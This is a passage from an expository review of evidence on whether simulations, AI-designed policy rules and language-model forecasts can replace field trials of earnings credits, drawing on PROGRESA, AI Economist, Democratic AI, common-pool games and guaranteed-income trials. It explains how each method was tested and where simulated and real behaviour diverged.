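Dropping the payments for the early grades reduced the simulated gain in schooling by about 30 percent, even though nearly all children attended those grades without being paid to. In the model, money for a young child lets the family do without an older child's wages, so the older child stays in school. Moving the money to the later grades instead made the gain about a quarter larger than under the original schedule, at slightly lower cost, although families whose children leave school early would get nothing.

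This is a small example of an optimized rule, and the evidence for it is better than usual because the model had first passed a test. But the predicted improvement depends on how teenagers respond to payments 43 percent higher than any in the trial. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago fitted a quite different model to both groups and also found a large benefit from moving the money to older children. This agreement is reassuring, but a trial of the new schedule would be a stronger test because both models use the same data.

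*The Best of Both Worlds* reviews tests of other models and reports mixed results. A much simpler model of school and work gave reliable forecasts for PROGRESA and for a similar programme in Ecuador. A job-search model of a Canadian earnings supplement did well in British Columbia but forecast too many moves into work in New Brunswick. A standard model of food spending predicted that urban Mexican families would spend a smaller share of their budgets on food once they received PROGRESA's cash, as families generally do when they become richer, but the share rose in a non-randomized comparison. The researchers suspect that paying the money to women made a difference, which the model could not capture because it treated each household as a single person.

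A tax simulator could be wrong in the same way if it treats a dollar of credit like any other dollar. Published results may also overstate how well models predict, since researchers have more reason to publish a forecast that worked.

### Simulated people made from language models

Developers often check language-model simulators by comparing the simulated people with real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether a close resemblance shows that a simulator also gets treatment effects right. They used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, some of whom received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change. Three language models answered in place of each participant, based on that person's profile. The answers covered belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a measure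 of environmental action, all on scales of 0 to 100.

On individual answers, the language models missed by an average of 24 to 26 points and ordinary regressions by 23 to 24. On treatment effects, the language models missed by about 9 points and the regressions by a little over 4. (The regressions had learned from human answers, so they are a yardstick, not a method for forecasting an untried message.)

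The reason is much the same as with the Mexican boys. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 60 to 62. A simulator that predicts 50 and 52 gets both levels wrong but the effect exactly right. One that predicts 60 and 68 is closer on both levels, but its predicted effect is four times the true effect.

Choosing prompts for their realism usually made estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared several prompts using only control-group participants, as a team would have to do before a trial. The most realistic prompt showed the model real answers from similar people, and it gave the smallest errors on individual answers for all three models. But it increased the errors in estimated treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another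 prompt, which had the model reason from values to beliefs to behaviour, reduced the effect errors in eight of the nine combinations, but a team selecting for realism would not have chosen it.

The simulations did worst on behaviour. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action among the real participants (0.11), but more strongly in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers (0.39). When Li and Ji reversed a message's argument, the simulated attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but simulated action followed no clear pattern. An earnings credit works through behaviour, such as taking a job, so this weakness matters more for Rule B than the errors on opinions.

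The three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and already old when the study appeared in April 2026. Current models may well make much smaller errors. But even with a better model, matching real-world levels isn't evidence that a simulation predicts effects correctly. In *LLM Economist*, for example, the simulated workers' skill levels match US census data, which makes the starting population realistic but provides very little evidence about whether those workers would respond to a tax cut as real workers do.

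### Forecasting the trial instead of the people

A language model can also forecast a trial's result without simulating anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked how large each effect would be. To keep the models from seeing the answers, she used only studies whose results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff and gave the models no web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

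The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 for a simple benchmark that predicts the average effect found in the other papers. The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained between 75 and 83 percent, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider.

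These are good forecasts, but a median error of 0.053 standard deviations is large compared with the gain forecast for a policy like Rule B. When 60 percent of people have jobs, one standard deviation of employment is 49 percentage points, so the median error is about 2.6 points. The simulator forecasts a gain of 4 points for Rule B.

Astra's forecasts were about as accurate, on average, as a trial with 140 people per arm. Their mean squared error was 0.0145 after subtracting the chance error in the trials' own results, and a trial with $n$ people per arm has an expected squared error of about $2/n$ in the same units. A few badly forecast papers account for most of Astra's error, so a typical forecast is more accurate. The average accuracy is still remarkable for forecasts that cost almost nothing, but the proposed trial of Rule B, with 2,350 people per arm, should be much more accurate.

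Vivalt's questions may also be easier than most. She started with 14,103 candidate questions and dropped those she couldn't match to a published result on a common scale. She also favoured studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast.

In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by simulating participants' answers and using them to predict treatment effects. Vivalt notes that they mainly studied survey experiments in psychology and political science. Their positive result does not rule out large errors like those in the climate study. Li and Ji point to earlier comparisons in which simulations correctly ranked effects but exaggerated their size. A correct ranking can help a team choose between two letters to claimants, but the team needs to know the size of the effect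 to decide whether a credit is worth its cost.

Direct forecasting has some advantages over simulation. A forecaster can use the results of similar trials, the fact that most effects are small, and clues in a study's plan about what the researchers expect. A simulation has to produce the effect as a small difference between two large averages, each with its own error. Vivalt's models were also much newer than Li and Ji's, so the two studies don't show which method is better.

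A direct forecast gives an optimizer less information, though, because it is a single number for a single outcome. It doesn't show which people changed their behaviour or how tax revenue would change. An optimizer could collect forecasts for thousands of rules and pick the rule with the highest one, but this would tend to select rules whose forecasts are too high. Vivalt measured errors on policies that researchers had chosen to study. Errors on policies chosen for their high forecasts would probably be larger and mostly too optimistic.

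Even when accurate, neither method reveals much about effects that trials don't measure. If a trial of Rule B is too small to change wages, a perfect forecast of its result also leaves out the effect of a wage change. Todd and Wolpin's school model has the same limitation because it keeps children's wages fixed. When they assumed instead that wages would rise by 25 percent as children left work for school, the gain in schooling fell to 85 percent of its original size for girls and 69 percent for boys. The model's success in the first year of payments couldn't show which assumption was closer to the truth, because wages may take longer than a year to adjust.

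### When a forecast could replace a trial

Harvey Rosen, an economist who reviewed the American housing experiments, concluded that researchers could have improved their estimates of how people respond to housing allowances without any experiment. Venti and Wise came close to agreeing. They trusted their model more than the trial, but said their confidence depended largely on having a trial to check the model against. Todd and Wolpin, leading advocates of model-based forecasts, write that these forecasts are no substitute for evaluating a policy once it exists.

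A forecast could reasonably replace a trial when the method has already predicted effects, not just levels, for similar policies and behaviour, and when its likely error is too small to change the decision. If a government has tested credits of $1,500 and $2,000, it probably doesn't need another trial for $1,800. If even the top of a well-tested forecast range is too low to justify a policy's cost, the government can drop the policy without a trial and spend the trial's budget on testing one whose value is less certain. Vivalt similarly recommends using forecasts to direct research to questions where the uncertainty is large and the answer could change a decision.

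Rule B doesn't meet these conditions. An optimizer chose it for its high score, and it may be very different from any policy that past trials have tested. Suppose the government would adopt it only if it raised employment by at least 2 points. A forecast of 4 points with a typical error of 2.6 can't reliably show whether it would, while a trial with 2,350 people per arm has a typical error of about 1 point. A more careful forecast from the simulator wouldn't help, because it would rest on the same assumptions about behaviour that made Rule B look good.

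## Trials in which people lived under AI-designed rules

Researchers have tried only a few AI-designed economic rules on real people, mostly in online games that last under an hour and pay a few pounds or dollars. In each game, software taxes the players or divides money among them, and the players decide how much to work or share. These games provide the most direct evidence so far on whether a rule that works on simulated people also works on real ones.

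### The AI Economist

The economy in *The AI Economist* is a video game. Players gather wood and stone, trade them with one another, and build houses for coins. Skilled players earn more per house, so they tend to build while the others gather and sell materials. The government taxes income and divides the revenue equally.

In the first version of the study, from 2020, Zheng and colleagues compared their optimized taxes with no taxes, the US federal schedule and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to taxes. They scored each policy by multiplying productivity (total income) by equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1). With four simulated players, the optimized taxes scored 16 percent higher than the Saez taxes. Compared with no taxes, the optimized taxes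 raised equality by 47 percent and lowered productivity by 11 percent.

Zheng and colleagues then recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under each of the four tax systems, in random order. A session took about half an hour and paid $11.26 on average, with a bonus that depended on income after tax and on the effort spent building. The AI-designed taxes did about as well as the Saez taxes on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. They scored higher than all three alternatives on a second measure, average well-being with extra weight on players who ended up with less.

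People react more slowly than software, and they found every trading screen too hard to use, so the team had to change the game:

| Change for the human trial | What it left untested |
|---|---|
| Players could not trade | Effects that reach one player through another's buying and selling |
| Moving and gathering cost no effort, and building cost 50 percent more | Whether taxes discourage gathering, the main work of less skilled players |
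| Income brackets shrank to a third of their size, because people earned less than the simulated players | Whether the schedule suits people as originally designed |
| A single schedule replaced taxes that the planner reset in every tax period | Whether the policy behind the 16 percent gain works on people |
| The analysis left out 14 of 125 games, those with very low production | Whether any of the taxes sometimes made production collapse |

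The loss of trading matters most. Under the Saez taxes, the simulated top builder gathered more materials itself and bought fewer from the others, so part of the AI taxes' advantage came through trade. In the 2022 journal version, Zheng and colleagues also report that raising the tax rate on the second-highest bracket lowered the incomes of the two least skilled players, who never earned enough to pay that rate. They lost income because the top builder bought fewer materials and the price of materials fell. A game without trade has almost none of this market feedback.

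The schedule that people faced, called "Camelback" after its shape, had been only competitive with the Saez taxes on both measures in simulation, so the tie among human players roughly matched the simulated result. The trial did not test the 16 percent gain, because nobody played under the policy that produced it.

The rule for excluding games is also a problem. Zheng and colleagues dropped every game that produced fewer than 1,000 coins because some players had lost their connection or never moved. But a tax can also change production. If a high tax rate had led some groups to give up, the analysis would have discarded those games. Dropping games based on connection records would have avoided this.

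The samples were also small. The tie comes from a first batch of 51 usable games, or about 13 for each tax system, and production varied widely from game to game. The win on the second measure comes from a different batch of 60 games, in which each group stayed together throughout. Only one measure was reported for each batch, so it is unclear whether the win would have appeared in both.

In the 2021 version, Zheng and colleagues leave out the human trial and state that all results come from simulation. The gain over the Saez taxes also changed, to 12 percent with four simulated players and 8.6 percent with ten. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) call the human results "somewhat equivocal", which seems fair.

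People in the trial blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and some trapped other players in corners, which the simulated players had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading was partly responsible, since a player who can't buy from the others has less to lose by shutting them out. They could have tested this by rerunning the simulated players in the simplified game and checking whether blocking appeared there too.

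### Democratic AI

Zheng and colleagues trained their simulated players to earn as much as possible, without data on how humans play. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained theirs to imitate people. They also gave the optimizer a different goal, to design a rule that players would vote for.

The investment game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount, such as 4 (in some games, everyone receives 10). Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

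Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the three poorer players put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The three standard rules in the study would divide it like this:

| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

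Under equal division, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of it, so contributions fall over time as people leave the giving to others. Paying players by the number of coins they contribute removes this problem but preserves the initial inequality. Paying them by the share of their own coins they contribute helps the poorer players, but the richer player here puts in 5 coins and gets back 3.9, so may stop contributing.

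To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues collected data from over 4,000 people in pilot games and trained neural networks to predict each player's next contribution from the game so far. These networks served as virtual players. The more a virtual player had received under a rule relative to its starting coins, the more likely it was to vote for that rule, because this measure had best predicted real people's votes. The optimizer then adjusted its rule over 10,000 rounds of training to win as many virtual votes as possible against the strongest standard rule, which paid players according to the share they contributed.

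New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and then voted between them. A rule's share of the group's votes was its chance of being used in a final set of paid rounds.

| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 776 | 66.2% |
| Payment by coins contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Payment by share contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
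| Human referees | 244 | 63.3% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They did too little to reward poorer players who gave most of what they had. Like ordinary payment by share, the AI's rule paid players mainly by the share of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. Its lead over ordinary payment by share was small, and the two did not differ reliably when starting coins were most unequal.

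### The same optimizer with rational players

Koster and colleagues also tested whether the human data made a difference. They trained a second rule the same way, but with "rational" players in place of the imitations of people. A rational player adjusts its contribution after each round to increase its own immediate payoff, assuming the others will keep contributing the same amounts. Both kinds of simulated player voted by the same formula.

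When starting coins were unequal, the optimizer's second rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. Although this favored a majority of players, when real people played under the rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and even the poorer players lost out. Of 736 people who played under both rules, 57.2 percent preferred the rule trained on imitations of people.

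This experiment is the best available evidence on how much the choice of simulated people matters, because the game, the optimizer and the voting formula stayed the same. When the optimizer was trained on rational players, it produced a rule that failed because real players reacted as people ordinarily do. When all players started with 10 coins, however, the two rules did about equally well, so the rational players seem to have been a good enough model there.

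That exception offers little reassurance about tax design, because a redistributive tax matters most where incomes are unequal. The simulated workers in *The AI Economist* also maximize their own well-being, so its taxes could have a similar weakness. But these workers learn over many games and plan ahead, while the rational players in the investment game looked only one round ahead. A better model of self-interest might have produced a better rule. Tacchetti and colleagues also describe a study of a similar game in which a rule trained on simulated learners carried over to people. The case for using human data is therefore strong in the investment game but weaker in general.

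Human data are also hard to get for a new policy. Researchers trained the virtual players on data from thousands of people who had played the same game, some under earlier versions of the AI's rule. A government that wants to optimize an earnings credit has no records of people living under the credit that the optimizer will choose. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox because researchers need a good model of people to find the rule, but need the rule to collect the data for the model.

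*HCMD-zero* (2022) describes a way around it, again in an investment game with paid players. Researchers start with a random rule, let people play under it and vote, train virtual players on the results, and optimize a new rule against them. They then test the new rule on people and repeat. Tacchetti and colleagues report that about seven cycles produced a rule more popular than strong rivals designed by humans. Each cycle is quick in an online game, but seven cycles could take a decade for an earnings credit, because people may need months to change jobs.

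### Sharing a common pool

The strongest human results come from *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). In their game, four players live off a common pool that holds at most 200 units, much like a fishery. In each round, a rule allocates some or all of the pool to the players. They keep part of what they get as earnings and return the rest, which grows by 40 percent. The game ends if the pool runs out.

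Dividing the pool equally lets players keep everything and rely on the others to refill it. Dividing it in proportion to what each player last returned punishes this, but a player who returns nothing even once gets nothing from then on and can never recover. Koster and colleagues trained virtual players on several hundred human games played under various mixtures of these two rules. An optimizer then looked for the rule with the highest total earnings. In the first test, 160 groups of real people played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule:

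| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI-designed | 65% | about 36% |

Total earnings under the AI's rule were about 150 percent higher than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other rules, and were more evenly distributed among the players. The AI cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

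The virtual players had also closely predicted the human results, including earnings, inequality and how long the pool would last. This was a held-out test, since no one in the training games had played under the AI's rule, and it is much better evidence for a simulator than anything in *The AI Economist*. The analysis leaves out about 10 percent of games because a player dropped out, which could bias the comparison.

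The simulator also predicted that games would last an average of 271 rounds under the AI's rule, compared with 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal one. No human game went past 40 rounds, so the first two figures are mostly extrapolation. In another experiment, groups played three shorter games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under a retrained version of the AI's rule and fell under the proportional rule, so the benefit at least didn't wear off as people got used to the rule.

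The AI's rule was a neural network, and nobody could explain it to the players in full. Koster and colleagues studied what it did and wrote a simple imitation. Let $R$ be the size of the pool and $c_i$ the amount that player $i$ last returned. Player $i$ receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4}+(1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},\qquad w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}.$$

The weight $w$ is the part of the pool that the rule divides equally. It is about 10 percent when the pool holds 180 units, 32 percent at 190 and 100 percent when the pool is full. The rule therefore limits equal sharing until the pool is large, and then includes everyone again.

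Real players earned about as much under the formula as under the neural network, with less inequality. Earnings were later somewhat higher under the retrained network than under the formula, but players clearly preferred the formula. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play under it again. Players had received an explanation of the formula, which may partly explain their preference. A team testing Rule B should consider adding a trial arm that uses a simple approximation of the optimized rule. If the approximation does nearly as well, a government will find it much easier to explain and defend.

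### Simulated taxes without a human test

More recent tax simulators use language models as households. Unlike the earlier work, the two best-known examples from 2025 did not have people live under their taxes. *LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) evaluated its tax schedules on language-model workers. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 language-model households over 120 months, with another language model setting the tax rates.

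In one setting of *LLM Economist*, the AI's schedule raised simulated welfare by 93 percent over the US schedule, and a tuned version of the Saez schedule raised it by 114 percent. These are very large gains for a change in tax rates. In that setting, a language model judges whether each worker is satisfied with the taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses well-being. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a mismatch of one tax bracket would cut a worker's well-being by half. Much of the gain may therefore come from the language model judging more workers satisfied, and nobody has measured whether real taxpayers feel anything similar.

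*TaxAgent* also reports that its own taxes produced the best long-run results, measured by equality multiplied by productivity. Wang and colleagues present this as empirical validation, but all the data come from the simulator. They found similar results when other language models set the taxes, but this doesn't test whether the simulated households behave like real ones.

The simulators give opposite results even for an economy without taxes. Abolishing taxes always gives the highest productivity in *The AI Economist*, because people keep what they earn, but the lowest in *TaxAgent*, along with unemployment above 10 percent. Part of the difference arises because *TaxAgent* measures productivity by average wealth and *The AI Economist* by total income. But an optimizer would learn very different lessons from the two, and more simulation can't show which is closer to the truth.

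Outside the laboratory, optimized rules have mostly decided who gets a limited service. ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, sends recorded advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, and its staff can call only some of those who are losing interest. In a randomized trial, an algorithm that chose whom to call kept more women listening than the usual approach did. This was an easier case than a tax because the women had little reason to change their behaviour to get a call, and phone calls don't affect wages or prices.

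Tacchetti and colleagues wrote that research on AI-designed social and economic rules was still "largely at a proof-of-concept stage", and that researchers in the field did not consider the rules ready for use. The journal accepted their review in July 2024, so it doesn't cover any later government pilots of AI-designed taxes or benefits. The published human tests of AI-designed taxes and redistribution described here all took place in games.

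### What a game can stand in for

One advantage of games over small field trials is that everyone in the economy lives under the rule. When the richest player stops contributing, the others feel the effect within a few rounds. A game with a working market could show a tax changing prices, though only in an economy of four people, where one person's decision can move the whole market.

Participants' behaviour is real, but their circumstances are very different from a taxpayer's. In the investment game, people received their coins by chance, and they may more fiercely defend money they have earned. Players risk a few dollars, but they can't lose a home or a career, and they don't have to arrange childcare or persuade an employer to change their hours. They know the game will soon end, so their choices are limited evidence of how people would respond to a permanent policy. Software applies the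 rule perfectly, so no one fails to claim a payment or hides income. Participants are people who sign up for online tasks, mostly in Britain and the United States.

For Rule B, a game would therefore be most useful before the field trial. Players could do a simple task for pay, with the credit topping up their earnings and shrinking as they earn more. If many of them misread the schedule, or stop working just before the credit starts to shrink, the team can fix the rule or the simulator for a few thousand dollars. The team should not use the game to estimate how many people will take a job, because knowing that a player does 10 percent more of an online task for an extra dollar barely helps predict whether a parent with two children would accept a shift across town.

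## What income and tax-credit trials found about work

Few responses affect the results of a simulated tax or benefit more than how much people work. If people work less than the simulator assumes, the government collects less tax and pays out more in benefits, so the policy costs more than the simulation predicted. Since 1968, researchers have measured this response in field trials of income supplements and tax credits, with payments that were far larger and lasted far longer than those in any online game.

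### Two effects on work

Economists distinguish two ways a payment can change how much people work. The income effect is that some people work less because having more money lets them afford more free time. The substitution effect is that people respond to how much they keep of each extra dollar they earn. A benefit that shrinks as earnings rise makes work less rewarding, while a credit that grows with earnings makes it more rewarding.

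A credit like Rule B involves both. Paycheck Plus, a trial for workers without children in New York and Atlanta, had a typical schedule. MDRC, the research organization that ran the trial, offered a bonus of up to $2,000 a year. People received the maximum if they earned between $6,667 and $18,000, and nothing above $30,000. If the bonus rises and falls evenly outside the flat middle, the two effects work out like this:

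| Annual earnings | Bonus | Change in bonus per extra dollar earned | Income effect | Substitution effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | +30 cents | None | More work |
| $4,000 | $1,200 | +30 cents | Less work | More work |
| $12,000 | $2,000 | None | Less work | None |
| $24,000 | $1,000 | −17 cents | Less work | Less work |

An optimizer that designs such a schedule has to balance these responses. Suppose it ends the bonus at $22,000 instead of $30,000. The government saves money on better-paid workers, but anyone who earns between $18,000 and $22,000 now loses 50 cents of bonus for each extra dollar earned. The optimizer will tend to withdraw the bonus too steeply if the simulator underestimates the substitution effect, and to set the maximum bonus too high if the simulator underestimates the income effect.

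The effects also differ in what they mean for welfare. In *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, a review for the Jain Family Institute, Landry (2024) points out that people who work less because they have more money are exercising a preference. People who work less to avoid losing a benefit are responding to a penalty the policy created, so their reduced work is more clearly an economic loss. In both cases the government loses tax revenue.

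### Cash that does not depend on earnings

A fixed monthly payment does not shrink as earnings rise, so a trial of one measures the income effect almost in isolation. Two recent trials are especially useful because the researchers could check people's answers against official employment records. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois, and *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) describes Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen.

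| | Texas and Illinois | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month for three years from November 2020 | €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 |
| Treated group | 1,000 people | 107 people |
| Control group | 2,000 people, who received $50 a month | 1,580 people |
| Who took part | Aged 21 to 40, with household income up to three times the poverty line | Aged 21 to 40, living alone, with net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month |
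| Payment compared with household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Effect on employment (standard error) | −3.9 points (1.7) | −0.3 points (2.5) |
| Effect on weekly hours (standard error) | −1.4 (0.6) | −1.3 (1.0) |

Vivalt and colleagues call their result a moderate effect on work, and Bernhard and colleagues report no effect on employment, but their results are closer than those descriptions suggest. The estimated changes in hours are almost the same. The employment estimates differ by 3.6 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is about 3, so chance alone could produce it. The German payments were larger relative to income, though, which makes chance a somewhat less plausible explanation.

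People in the two countries may have cut back on work in different ways. In Germany, the share working full-time fell by about 5 percentage points and the share working part-time rose by 3, although neither change is statistically clear. In the American trial, most of the reduction came from people who had left their main job or had not taken a new one. Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours. Before the American payments began, 44 percent of participants with jobs said they would prefer to work more hours or fewer. A simulator in which everyone can choose their hours freely could correctly predict the total change in work but still be wrong about who has a job.

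A simulation could also miss part of the response by treating each worker as if they lived alone. For every dollar the American participants received, their own income from other sources fell by about 16 cents, but their household's fell by about 29 cents. Partners cut their hours about as much as participants did. The German trial couldn't measure partners' responses because it recruited only people who lived alone.

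Even within one trial, the estimate depends on the data. Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024) quotes the first version of the OpenResearch abstract, which reported a fall of 2.0 percentage points in labour market participation. The 2025 revision estimates a fall of 2.2 points from the surveys alone, 6.6 from state unemployment-insurance records alone, and 3.9, its preferred figure, from the two combined. The state records leave out most gig work and self-employment, but Vivalt and colleagues found little sign that people had moved into such work. They suggest that some treated participants may have been reluctant to tell interviewers they had stopped working. A team that calibrated its simulator to the first version would have assumed about half the response in the revised one.

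WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026) reports that both the public and academic experts had substantially overestimated the German trial's effect on work beforehand. It is a statement from the university of Susann Fiedler, who co-led the trial, and gives no figures for the size of the error. The trial itself, with 107 treated people, could rule out only employment effects larger than about 5 points in either direction.

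### The disagreement over the American pilots

OpenResearch ran one of many guaranteed-income pilots in the United States. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count 122 that began between 2017 and 2025 and together paid about $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 of them were randomized trials with published results on employment. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, and their review has been read as contradicting that of the Jain Family Institute, which supports guaranteed income.

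Both reviews use the income elasticity of employment to compare pilots with different payments. This elasticity is the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in income, so a value of −0.1 means that a 10 percent rise in income lowers employment by 1 percent.

| Average | Pilots it covers | Effect on employment | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corinth and Mayhew, all | All 30 randomized pilots with employment results | +0.8 points | 0.04 (27 of the pilots) |
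| Corinth and Mayhew, large | Compton Pledge, OpenResearch, Chelsea Eats and BIG:LEAP | −3.2 points | −0.18 |
| Landry | Compton Pledge, OpenResearch, Chelsea Eats and Baby's First Years | About −1.3 points | −0.11 |

The average for all 30 pilots gives a trial with 100 treated people the same weight as one with 3,202. Half of the pilots had 151 treated people or fewer. With 151 treated people and 175 controls, the standard error is about 5.5 points even if nobody drops out, so a pilot could easily show a gain or loss of 10 points when the true effect is zero. The individual results range from −18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to +20 in Denver.

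Averaging the 26 small pilots should cancel most of the noise, though, and the result is still +1.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. Chance alone is a somewhat unlikely explanation for the gap between that and the large pilots' −3.2. Some of the gap may come from dropouts. In the pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate a dropout rate, an average of 37 percent of participants disappeared from the data, and nearly all the pilots relied on surveys alone. Some also used unusual definitions of work, such as counting unpaid care at home.

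The large pilots aren't all better. BIG:LEAP, in Los Angeles, lost 55 percent of its original sample. But leaving it out hardly changes the average, which is −3.0 points for the other three large pilots.

Landry selected pilots for quality as well as size, requiring proper randomization, a plan registered in advance and similar dropout rates in both groups. He gave more weight to the more precise results and concluded that guaranteed income has a minimal effect on work. A simple average of his four pilots, using Corinth and Mayhew's figures, would be −2.5 points, about twice his estimate. The weighting explains some of the difference. He also published in December 2024, so he probably used the earlier and smaller OpenResearch result.

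Landry's numbers support a less favourable conclusion than he drew. The elasticity of −0.11 has a standard error of 0.05, so it is distinguishable from zero. For a payment as large as OpenResearch's, it implies a fall in employment of about 2.4 points. Landry and the two critics therefore disagree more about whether a response of this size matters than about how people responded. One person in a hundred leaving work may be acceptable if poverty falls, but a policy optimization still has to include that effect.

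Estimates from outside these pilots vary even more. Corinth and Mayhew cite a review for the Congressional Budget Office that puts the elasticity between −0.1 and 0, and a study of the 2021 Child Tax Credit that puts it at −0.5 for low-income parents of young children. One study found that Alaska's yearly dividend to every resident had essentially no effect on work. The pandemic also complicates the pilots' results, since every pilot ran during it or soon afterwards, when governments were sending people money and the job market was changing quickly.

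### Trials that changed the reward for working

None of these cash pilots measured the substitution effect. Landry points out that critics who predicted an expanded Child Tax Credit would reduce work mostly blamed the loss of a bonus for having a job, which a pilot of unconditional cash can't test. This also matters for Rule B, because an earnings credit is supposed to work mainly by making a job pay more.

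The American income trials of 1968 to 1982 raised families' incomes but reduced the reward for working, because the payments shrank as families earned more. Both effects encouraged people to work less. The payments usually lasted three to five years. In 1985 the economist Philip Robins pooled the four trials and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, and wives and single mothers by about three. The combined sample was large, at about 8,700 people, but faulty randomization, dropouts and unreported earnings make the result less certain than a standard error would show. Unreported earnings, for instance, make the fall in work look larger than it was.

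Finland came close to testing the substitution effect alone. In 2017 and 2018, the government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size. Recipients kept the whole payment if they found a job, so the trial made work pay more without much changing their income while unemployed. If people were staying unemployed because work paid too little, more of them should have taken jobs. Bernhard and colleagues cite an analysis by Jouko Verho and two co-authors that found no effect on employment. The first year is the better test because in 2018 the government also tightened the rules for unemployed people, which affected the control group more.

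The Finnish result is a reason to be cautious about simulations in which people respond strongly to financial incentives. It doesn't show that nobody responds to them, because the participants were unemployed and many may have lacked skills, health or nearby jobs. A tax credit for people who already work could affect their hours in ways this trial was unlikely to detect.

B-MINCOME, which ran in poor districts of Barcelona from 2017 to 2019, varied the withdrawal rate. Some households lost part of their payment when they earned more, and others kept all of it. Comparing the two groups should isolate the substitution effect. But only about 1,000 households received payments, and the city divided them further by whether they also had to join training or other programmes. Even with just two equal groups, the standard error on the difference in employment would be about 3 percentage points. Overall,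 households that received payments were less likely than control households to have somebody in work, which is consistent with an income effect.

Of these trials, Paycheck Plus is the most similar to Rule B. Its $2,000 bonus was nearly four times the maximum federal credit then available to workers without children, which was $510 a year, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials. MDRC enrolled over 6,000 people in New York in late 2013 and 4,000 in Atlanta from October 2015. Half of each group, chosen at random, could claim the bonus for three years.

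MDRC's *Final Impact Findings from the Paycheck Plus Demonstration in Atlanta* cites research suggesting that a larger credit could raise employment and incomes among single adults by as much as 10 percent. If 60 percent of them would have worked anyway, employment would rise by up to 6 points. The trials were large enough to detect such a rise easily, with standard errors of roughly 1.3 points in New York and 1.5 in Atlanta. The bonus raised employment modestly in New York in 2015, more among women than among men, and had no clear effect on employment in Atlanta. The 10 percent upper estimate was therefore much too high, at least for a temporary bonus that people had to claim. Neither site showed a large fall in work among better-paid participants, which a strong response to the withdrawal rate would have produced.

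The bonus raised incomes without discouraging much work. But if most of a credit's simulated benefit comes from people entering work, as it does for Rule B, these results suggest that employment will rise less than the simulation predicts.

### From a trial result to the best credit

A team can use a trial to check a simulator's assumptions by converting the result into an elasticity. In the OpenResearch trial, about 58 percent of participants had jobs at the start, so a fall of 3.9 points is a fall of 6.7 percent. The treated group received $950 a month more than the control group, or $11,400 a year. That is 38 percent of the average household income of $29,900. The income elasticity of employment is therefore

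$$\eta=\frac{-3.9/58}{11{,}400/29{,}900}\approx\frac{-6.7\%}{38\%}\approx-0.18.$$

Vivalt and colleagues calculate −0.16 with a slightly different formula that uses after-tax income. If the standard error of 1.7 points is the only source of uncertainty, the 95 percent range for the simple version runs from −0.33 to −0.03.

A simulator might assume −0.05, the middle of the range in the Congressional Budget Office review. Bernhard and colleagues note that standard models of job search often leave out income effects entirely.

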